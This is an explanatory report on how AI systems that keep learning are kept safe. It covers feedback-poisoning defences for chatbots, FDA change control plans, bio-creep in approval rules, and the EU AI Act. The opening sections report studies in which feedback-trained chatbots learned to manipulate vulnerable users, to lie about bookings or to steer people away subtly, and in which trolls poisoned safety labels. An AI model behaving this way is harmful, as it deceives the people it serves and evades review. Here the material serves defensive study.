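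Williams and colleagues used simulated users, partly because testing this on people in distress would have been unethical, and they call their advice setting unrealistic. The vulnerable users were easy to spot because their descriptions often hinted that they were gullible, but the effect remained when the researchers removed those hints. The 2% result is best read as showing that training can produce such behaviour, and it is not an estimate of how often real products behave this way.

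### How well the defences worked

Ju and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of filters. They built a test called SafetyMix, in which simulated users labelled messages as safe or unsafe and a classifier learned from the labels. Half the users were trolls. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time, while "gaslight trolls" submitted only abusive messages that were hard to recognise as such and labelled them all safe.

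To filter the labels, the researchers split them into several parts, trained a model on all but one, and used it to predict the labels in the remaining part. They could then drop individual labels that disagreed with the predictions, drop every label from users whose labels disagreed too often, or do both. The table gives the final classifier's error rate on clean messages.

| Filter | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
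|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Drop suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Drop both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Weigh each label by its user's record | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove all troll data, with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Dropping both the worst users and the remaining suspicious labels removed most of the damage from ordinary trolls. All of these filters did worse than no filter against gaslight trolls. The data held no correctly labelled examples of the subtle abuse from which the checking model could learn. Each run used only about 200 training messages, so the pattern matters more than the exact figures.

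The filter that weighs labels by user gives each one a score

$$s = \alpha f + (1-\alpha) g,$$

where $f$ is the probability that the checking model assigns to the user's label, $g$ is the average of that probability over the same user's other labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Take a doubtful label with $f = 0.4$ and let $\alpha = 0.5$. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.65, and if they average 0.1, it is 0.25. A cut-off at 0.5 would keep the label from the first user and drop the same label from the second. On a small set of real BlenderBot conversations, this method also identified poor messages better than one that judged each message alone. An attacker could presumably get round it by giving honest ratings for a while first.

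In Meta's BlenderBot work, human review helped more than filtering out unreliable users. A reward model trained on users' raw ratings matched the judgement of paid workers 80.7% of the time, and dropping unreliable users raised this only to 82.0%. A model trained on about 23,000 labels from paid workers reached 88.8%, although users had supplied four times as many labels. This comparison somewhat favours the paid workers, because workers of the same kind labelled the test set. Adding the filtered user ratings to the workers' labels raised the figure only to 89.2%.

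Williams and colleagues tried using another language model to reject harmful conversations before training. This reduced harm in several settings but failed in others. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about reservations but learned to talk people out of travelling, which is harder for a reviewer to notice. Even in the therapy setting, the model could learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the reviewer let through. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could mislead a developer into releasing it.

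Delay gives a company time to do all this, and training in batches, as BlenderBot did, would have kept a flood of abuse like the one aimed at Tay from reaching other users the same afternoon. None of these researchers measured the effect of delay by itself. Hillel's attack and Williams's manipulation worked on models trained in batches, so delay helps only if somebody uses it to find the bad data or test the new version for the right faults.

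More recently, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommended recording how fast each source submits feedback and raising an alarm at sudden shifts, such as a 400% jump in five-star ratings from one region. The paper reports no test of this. Such an alarm might catch a campaign like the one from 4chan, but a hundred false ratings spread over several weeks and many accounts would be much harder to tell from ordinary use.

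## How can an approved medical algorithm change under FDA rules?

A company that sells a medical algorithm in the United States normally has to send the FDA a new application for each significant change. Since the end of 2022, the law has also let the FDA approve a list of future changes together with the device, so the company can make them later without asking again. The FDA calls this list, with the tests that each change must pass, a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

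### Why a change normally needs a new application

According to the Congressional Research Service, a device's route to market depends mostly on its risk. Most AI devices carry moderate risk and go through a "510(k)" notification, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A novel device of low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route. High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires clinical evidence.

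On every route, the FDA judges the version the maker submits. If the maker later changes a 510(k) device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or makes a major change to its intended use, it has to file a new 510(k). For smaller changes, it only has to keep records under its quality system, the procedures that device companies must follow when they design and manufacture a product. The rule for PMA devices is broader and generally requires a supplementary application for any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

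These rules work well enough for a surgical instrument that stays the same for years, but they fit machine learning badly, because a maker retrains a model to change its performance. Suppose a company sells software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and it collects 50,000 new images a year. Retraining on them would probably improve the software, but the new version would also make some mistakes that the old one didn't, so the company would generally have to apply again. It might well decide that a small improvement wasn't worth an application.

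### From a proposal to a law

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper proposed that makers describe changes to their algorithms in advance. It called the list of changes the "pre-specifications" and the method for making them the "algorithm change protocol". The agency asked the public 18 questions about the idea, and in January 2021 it published an action plan in which it promised to develop the idea.

Congress gave the idea legal force on 29 December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US law on medical devices. Under it, a maker needs no new 510(k) or PMA supplement for a change consistent with a plan the FDA has already approved or cleared. The FDA may attach conditions, such as performance requirements or a duty to notify people if the device doesn't work as the plan intended. The section covers every type of device, not only software, as officials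 pointed out in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers.

The agency issued draft guidance on plans for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. According to the webinar, the policy stayed largely the same, but the final text covered all AI rather than only machine learning, named the kinds of application that could include a plan, and allowed some additional types of change. The guidance contains only recommendations, so a maker's legal right to skip a new application comes from section 515C and the plan the FDA authorised for its device.

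The FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, and that version is now in force. The FDA's summary describes the same three-part plan and three routes to market. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a summary from the law firm Ballard Spahr, lists a decision flowchart and example scenarios, which the December text also had. Neither summary mentions a change of policy, so the reissue probably altered details at most.

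### What a plan contains

The FDA's December 2024 text divides a plan into a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment.

In the description, the maker states what it intends to change and why. The FDA recommends proposing a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, so a promise to "improve the algorithm with new data" would presumably be too vague. The maker of the mammogram software might propose the three changes below, one of each kind that the guidance considers suitable. The pass marks are invented.

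| Kind of change | Change to the mammogram software | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Better performance on the same type of input | Retrain once a year on new images from scanners that the device already accepts | Sensitivity doesn't fall, and specificity falls by no more than 2 points |
| New source of the same type of input | Accept images from another manufacturer's scanner | Accuracy on the new scanner's images is within 3 points of accuracy on the old ones |
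| Use in a specific group of patients | Support a claim about women with very dense breast tissue, after training on more of their images | Sensitivity and specificity in that group both exceed a fixed minimum |

Changes made under a plan have to stay within the device's intended use, so the maker couldn't use one to turn the mammogram software into a lung cancer detector. The FDA also thinks most changes to a device's indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for, would be too hard to judge in advance.

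The modification protocol says how the maker will carry out each change, and it has four components.

- **Data.** The maker explains how it will collect new cases, who will decide the right answer for each one, and how it will replace old cases as patients and medical practice change. It must keep the test cases away from the model during training, and they should generally come from different hospitals. Otherwise the model might learn the quirks of one hospital's scanner and score well for the wrong reason.
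- **Retraining.** The maker identifies which parts of the software may change and what will trigger retraining, for instance a certain number of new cases or signs of drift. Changes to the network's structure, such as extra layers, need their own justification.
- **Performance evaluation.** The maker fixes its measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance, and compares each new version with both the original and the latest one. If a version fails, the maker records the failure and does not release it.
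- **Update procedure.** The maker describes how the new version will reach users, what it will tell them, what happens to users of older versions, and how it will monitor the device afterwards. Each label should describe the version that the user actually has.

As an exception to the rule on failures, the maker may rerun a failed test if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. That seems reasonable if a hospital sent corrupted files, but it lets the company decide whether its own explanation is valid.

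In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and considers how the changes interact and what their combined effect is. For example, the mammogram software might lose some accuracy on older scanners after training on images from the new scanner, and yearly retraining could reduce or increase that loss. The manufacturer has to explain how the tests in the protocol would detect it.

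The FDA reviews the maker's plan for future changes along with the device and may ask for revisions. If it still isn't satisfied, it can authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan. After authorisation, the maker runs the tests and keeps the results in its own files. The FDA does not see each new version before it is used on patients, and when the maker later applies for a different change, the agency doesn't intend to reassess whether the planned changes were adequate. Patients therefore depend on the maker to follow the approved testing procedure. If the plan sets a low pass mark, several worse versions could get through, with no later review to stop them.

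### When a change falls inside the plan

Before releasing a new version under the plan, the maker asks two questions:

1. Does the description of modifications list this change?
2. Did the maker follow the protocol's methods, and did the new version meet its pass marks?

If the plan lists a change and the maker follows the protocol, the maker documents the change and releases it. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply. Suppose the mammogram company adds a feature that estimates a woman's risk of future cancer. The plan doesn't list the feature, so the company has to work out whether it needs a new application, as it would for a device with no plan. If the company makes a listed change but tests the result on images from the training hospitals, it has departed from the protocol and will probably need a new application too. This is because the FDA only allows a change in a plan if the change would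 normally require an application.

If a maker changes a device without following the plan, the FDA would generally treat the device as "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms that allow it to seize products or seek a court injunction. A maker may decide not to carry out a planned change, or may file an ordinary application for it instead.

The plan itself is hard to change. A maker that wants to add a fourth change or relax a pass mark will generally need a new application. According to the webinar, a plan applies only to the version of the device with which the FDA authorised it. If the maker significantly changes the device outside the plan, it has to establish the plan again for the modified device.

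The FDA recommends that the label say the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan for changes, so that doctors know an update may alter its performance. The device's public summary should also outline the planned changes and the tests they must pass.

### Automatic updates, local versions and frequency

In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA says it will consider plans that include automatic updates. The maker has to state whether software or people will carry out each change. The agency says that devices that update themselves are more complex to assess, suggests that makers limit how far the updates can go, and advises them to consult it early. For example, the mammogram software might be allowed to adjust only the score at which it marks an area as suspicious, within a range that the maker has already tested.

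Makers can also propose local adaptation, in which the device changes differently across hospitals or patients. The plan must explain which local conditions justify a change, and the labelling should describe each site's modifications. Monitoring may also have to differ, since results from one hospital would reveal little about a version used only at another.

The maker should also say how often it expects to update the device. Under the guidance, a plan could in principle cover anything from updates once a year or less, which the guidance calls "primarily 'locked'", to continuous change as the device processes new data.

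The other requirements make very frequent updates difficult. Every change must pass a test with fixed pass marks on cases the model has never seen, and the maker must document the result and keep the label accurate. Software could automate much of this work, but it couldn't easily automate the supply of confirmed diagnoses, which is a bigger obstacle in medicine than in email.

### Fibresolve: one planned change

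*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes a change made to Fibresolve under an authorised plan. Fibresolve is software from IMVARIA that helps to diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to distinguish IPF from more than 200 other lung diseases, and when scans are inconclusive, patients may need a surgical biopsy, which some do not survive. The FDA authorised Fibresolve through the De Novo route in 2024, along with the plan for changing it.

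Version 1 used only a chest CT scan. The one planned change in version 2 was to add a second neural network, which uses the scan together with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath). The software combines the outputs of both networks. If any of the extra information is missing, it falls back on version 1, as it did for 29 of the 300 patients in the test.

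IMVARIA ran both versions on the same 300 patients from two US centres, 83 with IPF and 217 with other lung diseases. Sensitivity is the share of IPF patients the software identifies, and specificity is the share of the others it rules out.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
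| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan required version 2 to be "non-inferior" to version 1, with a margin of 10 percentage points. A non-inferiority margin is the largest loss of performance that a new version may show and still count as no worse than the old one. Let $\Delta$ be the new version's sensitivity minus the old one's. A test on a limited number of patients gives a range of plausible values for $\Delta$, and the new version passes if the bottom of the range is above the margin:

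$$\Delta_{\text{lower}} > -10.$$

For sensitivity the bottom of the range was −1.2 and for specificity it was −0.5, so version 2 passed easily on both.

Based on this result, version 2 is unlikely to be much worse than version 1, but the evidence that it's better is weak. The two versions disagreed on 10 of the 300 patients. Judging from the totals, version 2 was right on eight of them and version 1 on two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 11% of the time. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call the improvement modest and say it wasn't statistically significant.

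A margin of 10 points also allows a large loss. If true sensitivity fell by that much, the software would find about 26 of the 83 IPF patients instead of 34. IMVARIA based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for version 1's performance. For sensitivity in these patients, that interval ran from 31.0% to 51.7%. Under this method, a smaller original study could have allowed the next version to lose more, because the interval would have been wider.

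The plan also required version 2 to meet the fixed targets that version 1 had met, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. For sensitivity, this requirement probably mattered more than the 10-point margin. By a rough calculation at the usual 5% significance level, a version that found only 32 of the 83 patients would have failed the sensitivity target, even though that is just two fewer than version 1 found and well within the margin.

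The comparison was not independent. IMVARIA staff co-wrote the paper, and the company keeps the full design and training procedure secret, so outsiders can't reproduce version 2. The comparison also reused the 300 patients from the study that supported the original authorisation. None of them had been in the training data, but IMVARIA already knew how version 1 had performed on them and could have made design choices that happened to suit them. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the study is no substitute for validation on new patients. Reusing the same patients does have the advantage that any difference between the versions' results can't come from differences between patients.

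Both versions found only 11.8% of IPF cases among patients with well-preserved lung function, so the extra information didn't help with early disease, where diagnosis is hardest. On the thin-slice scans for which Fibresolve is intended, version 2 found 57.5% of cases and version 1 found 55.0%, a difference of one patient in 40.

IMVARIA's staff and co-authors argue that such improvements could take years to reach patients under the older rules and that plans greatly shorten the wait, but they don't measure the time saved. The argument is plausible, since comparing two versions on stored scans is much quicker than running a new clinical study. Still, three more patients in 83 is a small gain on which to judge the system.

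The study also shows why Fibresolve couldn't easily learn from each new patient. The median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days, so software that updated itself after every scan would have to wait about seven months for a reliable diagnosis or learn from a provisional one. Surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of the group. In ordinary use, fewer patients presumably have surgery, so some diagnoses might never be certain.

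### Few makers have a plan

Of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The first of these plans dates from the third quarter of 2023, more than a year before the final guidance.

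Dabek and colleagues call the low figure a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified. They found that companies with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, so inexperience is probably not the main barrier. Plans are optional, and some makers may not intend to retrain their models. Others may not know before authorisation what they will want to change. A plan is also less useful to a company that expects to make significant changes outside it, because the company would have to resubmit the plan with the modified device.

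The public documents are often incomplete. They listed the planned changes for 90% of the devices with plans, but described the protocol for 83%, a plan to notify users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. Of the makers with a notification plan, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions, 33% on messages in the software and 30% on direct correspondence, and many used more than one method. A doctor who doesn't reread the instructions could miss an update to some devices. These figures cover only authorised plans, so they don't show how many companies have released a new version under one.

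There is no sign that the FDA had authorised a device that retrains itself continuously in clinical use by October 2026. The Congressional Research Service's June 2026 briefing mentions none. *FDA Perspective*, a November 2025 set of slides on generative AI for mental health by an official in the agency's Digital Health Center of Excellence (Guerrieri, 2025), lists several open questions. These include what boundaries a plan should set for automatic updates, how specific a plan can be about generative AI, and how to keep labels current when software updates itself. Some public summaries leave out parts of the plan, so a device with limited automatic updates could have escaped notice. But the FDA or the maker would probably have announced a device that learned from every patient, since it would be a notable first.

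Generative AI, which includes language models, has made even less progress with the FDA. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency does not appear to have authorised any device that uses it. In March 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" designation to an application from RecovryAI that patients would use directly. This status offers closer contact with the agency during development and is a step towards review, but it is not an authorisation.

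### Monitoring instead of freezing

A plan controls deliberate changes to the software, but a device can also get worse when nobody changes it. Babic, Gerke and colleagues raised this objection in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019), published the same year as the FDA's discussion paper. They argued that the distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms, and the FDA's approach to it, missed the central risks of medical AI, including drift and instability in the model itself. They proposed that regulators and others jointly and continuously monitor how algorithms work in different and changing settings.

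The mammogram software illustrates their concern. A hospital buys new scanners that produce slightly sharper images, and the software begins to miss small tumours. Its weights haven't changed since the FDA reviewed them, so the maker has followed every rule about changes. A regulator who checked only whether the algorithm was locked would not detect the problem.

This is a good argument against assuming that a frozen device is safe, but a much weaker one for relaxing control over updates, because monitoring detects a bad update only after some patients have received wrong results. Monitoring is also slow when diagnoses are slow. Suppose a hospital sees 20 IPF patients a year and the software's sensitivity falls from 41% to 31%. The software would find about six patients instead of eight, a difference that could easily be chance, and the hospital would learn of it months later. Many hospitals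 would have to pool their results to detect the drop, which is presumably one reason Babic and colleagues wanted the monitoring to be cooperative. Testing before release and monitoring afterwards catch different faults, and a plan can link the two by making drift a trigger for retraining.

The FDA has moved some way towards this view, mostly through recommendations. In its December 2024 guidance, it expects makers with change control plans to monitor safety and performance as they update their devices. In a draft on the whole life of AI devices, summarised in Guerrieri's slides, it extends this advice to makers without such plans. The agency warns there that changes in input data can degrade a device in ways that are hard to spot, and says that makers should have a plan to detect and respond to them. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices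 in real use, including what should trigger a response.

Makers of all types of medical device must already report harmful events. Such reports are a poor way to detect a slow loss of accuracy, because a doctor who never learns that the software missed a tumour cannot report it.

It isn't settled whether the FDA has enough power to require more. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify what changes to its legal powers it would need to oversee AI devices. Congress later ordered the FDA to assess its authority over monitoring after release and to report back within 90 days of the 2026 funding law. Others think the existing powers are enough. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA has recently become somewhat more deregulatory in certain areas, and officials have considered exempting several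 types of AI radiology device from premarket notification. Makers could then sell those devices without FDA clearance, and monitoring would have to catch faults that the review might have found.

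## Can a series of small approved updates make a system worse?

A series of small approved updates can make a system worse if each new version only has to be about as good as the one before it. A non-inferiority margin lets a version pass even if it has lost a little accuracy. If the maker then compares the next version with that one, it can lose a little more. Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where a new drug can pass as no worse than an older one that had itself passed as no worse than a still older one.

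Fibresolve, the lung software, gives convenient numbers. Version 1 had a sensitivity of 41%, and version 2 had to stay within 10 percentage points of it. Suppose version 3 only had to stay within 10 points of version 2, and version 4 within 10 points of version 3. In the worst case, sensitivity would fall like this:

$$41\% \to 31\% \to 21\% \to 11\%$$

After three approvals the software would find about 9 of the 83 patients with the disease instead of 34, and every version would have passed its test. If the maker compared every version with version 1, the minimum detection rate would stay at 31% however many updates it released. In general, with starting performance $s_0$, margin $m$ and $k$ updates, performance can fall to $s_0 - km$ if each version is compared with the one before it, but only to $s_0 - m$ if every version is compared with the first.

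Fibresolve's own plan wouldn't allow the fall to 11%, because each version must also show a sensitivity above 30%. It is less clear which earlier version the plan compares each update with, because Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues refer in one place to the "originally authorized version" and in another to the "prior version". These are the same software for version 2 but won't be for version 3.

The worst case is also unlikely, because the test requires good evidence that the loss is smaller than the margin. A version that was truly 10 points worse would pass only about 5% of the time. Versions with smaller losses pass much more easily. Versions 1 and 2 of Fibresolve rarely disagreed, and by a rough calculation from that rate of disagreement, a version 3.5 points worse than its predecessor would pass about four times in five. If each test used a fresh group of 83 patients, three such versions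 in a row would all pass about half the time, and the last would be 10.5 points worse than version 1. Tested directly against version 1, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing.

A series of updates can make a system worse even if every version is required to be better at something than the last. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next lowers specificity by 2.5 and raises sensitivity by 1.25. Each trade is defensible, but after both updates the two measures are each 1.25 points lower, and after four such pairs they are each 5 points lower.

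### Simulated update policies

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this kind of trade in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In their simulation, a maker repeatedly proposed new versions, and a fixed rule determined whether each one was released. A version passed a comparison with an earlier one if it was better on either sensitivity or specificity and no more than 5 points worse on the other. They counted an approval as bad if the new version failed this standard against any previously approved version.

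The table shows three of their scenarios. In the first, the proposed versions slowly get worse through trades like the one above. In the second, they improve for 15 rounds and then alternately get worse and better. In the third, the maker retrains the same simple model on a growing pile of data. "Bad approvals" is the average number in the worst stretch of 15 rounds.

| Rule for releasing a version | Slow deterioration: bad approvals | Slow deterioration: final sensitivity | Ups and downs: bad approvals | Ups and downs: final sensitivity | Growing data: average sensitivity over the run |
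|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Compare with the original | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.30 | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with every approved version, under an error budget | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Release everything | not shown | worthless | 15.00 | 71.1% | 92.2% |

Comparing each new version with the last approved one led to bio-creep in the first scenario, with a loss of about 7 points on each measure. Comparing with the original version prevented this but did badly in the second scenario. Once the software had improved well beyond the original, a new version could lose most of the gain and still pass, because the test protected only the original level of performance.

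The fourth rule did well in both scenarios. It compares a candidate with the approved versions in order, oldest first, and stops at the first failure. It also guards against approvals by chance, which become likely when a maker keeps testing. If each useless version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 will pass is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Feng and colleagues therefore limit the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of this allowance, and the maker gets that part back when the test drops out of the window.

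A variant returns some of the budget early when a version proves better than the last proven improvement. It counts proven improvements rather than approvals, because a maker could collect approvals by switching back and forth between two equivalent versions. Its results were almost the same.

The fourth rule delays useful updates. If its error budget is spread evenly, each test is allowed an error rate of about 1.3% instead of 5%, and by a rough calculation it needs about 50% more cases to detect the same improvement. In the growing-data scenario, the rule ended at 95.2% sensitivity, against 95.8% for releasing everything, but its average over the run was almost 10 points lower because users waited longer for the better versions. The scenario probably exaggerates this loss. Its first model had only 20 training cases, so almost any update was a large improvement, whereas a device on the market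 would start from something much better. The fourth rule's average sensitivity was 1.5 points lower than that of the looser rule that used the last approved version.

Feng and colleagues conclude that suitable rules can control bio-creep without substantially holding back good updates. The simulations support this under stable conditions, which their guarantees assume. When patients or medical practice change, last year's data may not show which version is better now. In one simulation, every candidate was worse on average than the version in use, but the ranking kept changing, so some candidates looked better for a while, and the safer rule approved some of them. Average sensitivity was 68.7% with this rule, compared with 71.2% for never updating, and the gap was 14 percentage points at the final time point.

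*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this weakness by looking for approval rules that still limit errors when the data shift. It also allows for makers who use past results to change how they produce new versions. Feng and colleagues' rules can't control errors indefinitely without large losses elsewhere, so they suggest that human experts could do a full analysis every couple of years, with an automatic rule handling the updates in between.

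### Which version the FDA uses for comparison

The FDA recommends that change plans compare an updated device with both the original device and the latest version. This is close to what the simulations support, since comparing with the original guards against creep and comparing with the latest version protects recent gains. But an improvement made in version 3 could still be lost gradually by version 6 without any update failing either comparison.

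In a hypothetical example from the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a company retrains the software behind an intensive-care alarm to reduce false alarms. Sensitivity may fall, but only within a set margin of the original device, "the version of the device without any modifications". FDA staff described the general standard similarly in the agency's webinar, saying that a device changed under a plan should remain as safe and effective as the same device without the changes. The FDA would judge each plan's choice of comparator.

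Congress also required a fixed comparator for some 510(k) applications. In these applications, a company compares its device with an older one, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change plan, the company must use the version that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan. This prevents a company from letting its product decline under a plan and then using the declined version as the standard for its next application.

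The reference can still change if the company files a new 510(k) for the updated device and the FDA clears it, because the updated device then becomes an eligible predicate. Suppose mammogram software starts at 90% sensitivity, its plan allows a loss of 3 points, and several updates bring it down to 87.5%. The company then files a new 510(k) to add a feature, and the FDA finds the device substantially equivalent to the 90% version. The 87.5% version can now serve as the predicate, and a new plan with the same margin would presumably allow sensitivity to fall another 3 points, to 84.5%.

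The FDA does at least review each of these steps. The application should summarise the changes made under the plan so that the FDA understands the device's current performance, which would give reviewers a chance to see the loss. But the FDA doesn't intend to reopen the earlier changes, and the result depends on how much loss reviewers accept as equivalent. Bio-creep would be slower through repeated clearances than through unreviewed updates, and the FDA could stop it at any application.

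### How many cases a test needs

Margins are often wide because narrow ones are expensive. Suppose software is right 90% of the time and the maker wants to notice if a new version is right only 88% of the time. With a separate group of patients for each version, the number of cases needed per version is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1 = 0.90$ and $p_2 = 0.88$. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The answer is about 3,800 cases, each with a confirmed right answer. Proving that an equally good version is less than 2 points worse takes nearly as many, about 3,500. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, detecting a fall of 1 point takes about 14,700.

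A company that updated its software every day and tested each version on 3,800 new cases would need about 1.4 million confirmed cases a year. Testing is harder for rare diseases, because only patients who have the disease count towards sensitivity. If 5 women in every 1,000 screened have breast cancer, a test with 3,800 cancers requires 760,000 screenings. A company that collected 50,000 screenings a year would need about 15 years to gather enough for one test.

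Running both versions on the same patients greatly reduces the number of cases needed, because the cases on which they agree no longer add noise to the comparison. If the versions disagree on 4% of cases and the new one is 2 points worse overall, about 780 cases are enough to detect the decline. A 4% disagreement rate is realistic for a modest update, since Fibresolve's two versions disagreed on 3.3% of cases. But 780 patients is still a lot for a daily test in most branches of medicine.

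Testing each daily update may be the wrong aim anyway. Suppose each one lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Detecting one such loss with separate groups of cases would take about 140 million cases, so every update would look harmless. Over a year the losses would add up to 3.65 points. The maker could detect that with about 1,200 cases per version by comparing the current software with a copy saved a year earlier. A saved reference therefore prevents creep and also greatly reduces the number of cases needed to detect it. But patients would have used the declining software in the meantime.

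### Using the same test cases again

Confirmed cases are so scarce that makers have a strong reason to reuse them. A test set works because the model's design doesn't depend on it, and each reuse weakens that independence. Suppose a maker builds 20 versions, all truly 90% accurate, and scores them on the same 1,000 cases. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best will score about 91.8% by luck. The maker releases it, builds the next 20 from it and picks the highest score again. Repeating this gradually fits the software to the test cases, even though nobody has trained it on them.

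The FDA's guidance allows makers to reuse test data and doesn't set a maximum number of uses. One of the many example questions in an appendix is what will stop makers who plan reuse from learning too much about the test data and results. Reusing Fibresolve's 300 test patients once probably did little damage, but a tenth version tested on them would be much harder to trust.

The simplest remedy is to test each version only on cases collected after it was complete. Feng and colleagues do this, and their error guarantees depend on it, but such cases are in short supply. The researchers also point to methods from machine-learning competitions, where many teams submit models against one hidden test set. These methods limit how much each score reveals, for instance by adding a little random noise, but they can't evaluate a version that needs information nobody recorded for the old cases. If Fibresolve's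 next version used a new blood test, the company couldn't evaluate it on the 300 stored patient records.

### When the software changes the outcomes

New cases have their own problem, because doctors act on the software's predictions. Suppose a hospital alarm flags 100 patients as about to deteriorate, and 40 of them would have done so without help. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. The hospital's records now show 10 correct alarms and 90 false ones, although 40 were correct.

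If the maker retrains on these records, the new version learns that such patients are usually safe. It looks better in a test on the same records because it raises fewer "false" alarms. Once the hospital installs it, doctors stop treating those patients early and the 40 deteriorate. The test compared the versions correctly on the available records, but treatment prompted by the old version had changed the outcomes in them.

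The distortion can also make the software look better than it is. If 100 women in a screening programme have cancer, the software might flag 60 of them, and biopsies confirm the disease. Doctors have no reason to examine the other 40 closely, and only 10 of their cancers are found before the maker runs its test. Measured sensitivity is then 60 out of 70, or 86%, when the true figure is 60%. Feng and colleagues raise this kind of difficulty with a blood test for early cancer that the company GRAIL was developing. The test was meant to predict whether a doctor would diagnose cancer within 30 months. They warn that this outcome might not be measurable at all, because the test result would probably change what patients and doctors did.

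More data doesn't fix either error, since the extra cases carry the same distortion. A hospital could get clean outcomes by hiding the software's output for a random group of patients and recording what happens to them. But this is hard to justify if the warnings probably help, and the group would have to be small. If a hospital hid the output for 5% of patients, it would need 76,000 patients in total to collect 3,800 clean cases.

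A maker can also test on records from before the software was on sale. According to Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, Fibresolve's test patients entered registries and clinical trials between 2005 and 2018. That was years before the FDA authorised the software, so its use in ordinary practice couldn't have affected their diagnoses. Such records are limited, become less reliable as a test when reused, and come from an earlier generation of scanners and patients. The maker can replace them with newer cases, but the more widely doctors use the software, the more the diagnoses in them will reflect its output.

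## How do EU law and aviation regulators treat systems that keep learning?

The European Union lets companies describe future changes before release and make them later without a new assessment, much as the FDA does with its change plans. The EU rule covers many uses of AI besides medicine but gives little guidance on what the description must contain. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects makers to show that each new version is safe, and it treats software that keeps learning in service as a subject for research.

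### When an update creates a new system

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these have uses that the Act lists as sensitive, such as screening job applicants. Others are products, or safety components of products, that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. Before release, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on training data, accuracy and human oversight.

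Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. The modified system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

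*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department then starts using the system to pick existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification, because they alter the system's purpose and the vendor never assessed them.

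Smaller changes are harder to classify. The department might periodically retrain the system on the latest twelve months of applications, or lower the score needed to reach the shortlist. The vendor might replace the system's language model with a newer one. These changes don't alter the system's purpose, but they may make it less accurate for some groups of applicants. Whether such a change is substantial depends largely on what the vendor anticipated in the first assessment.

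### Changes described in advance

Article 43(4) makes an exception for high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market". According to the copy in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the initial conformity assessment and included it in the technical documentation. That documentation must describe the planned changes in detail and explain the technical measures that will keep the system compliant.

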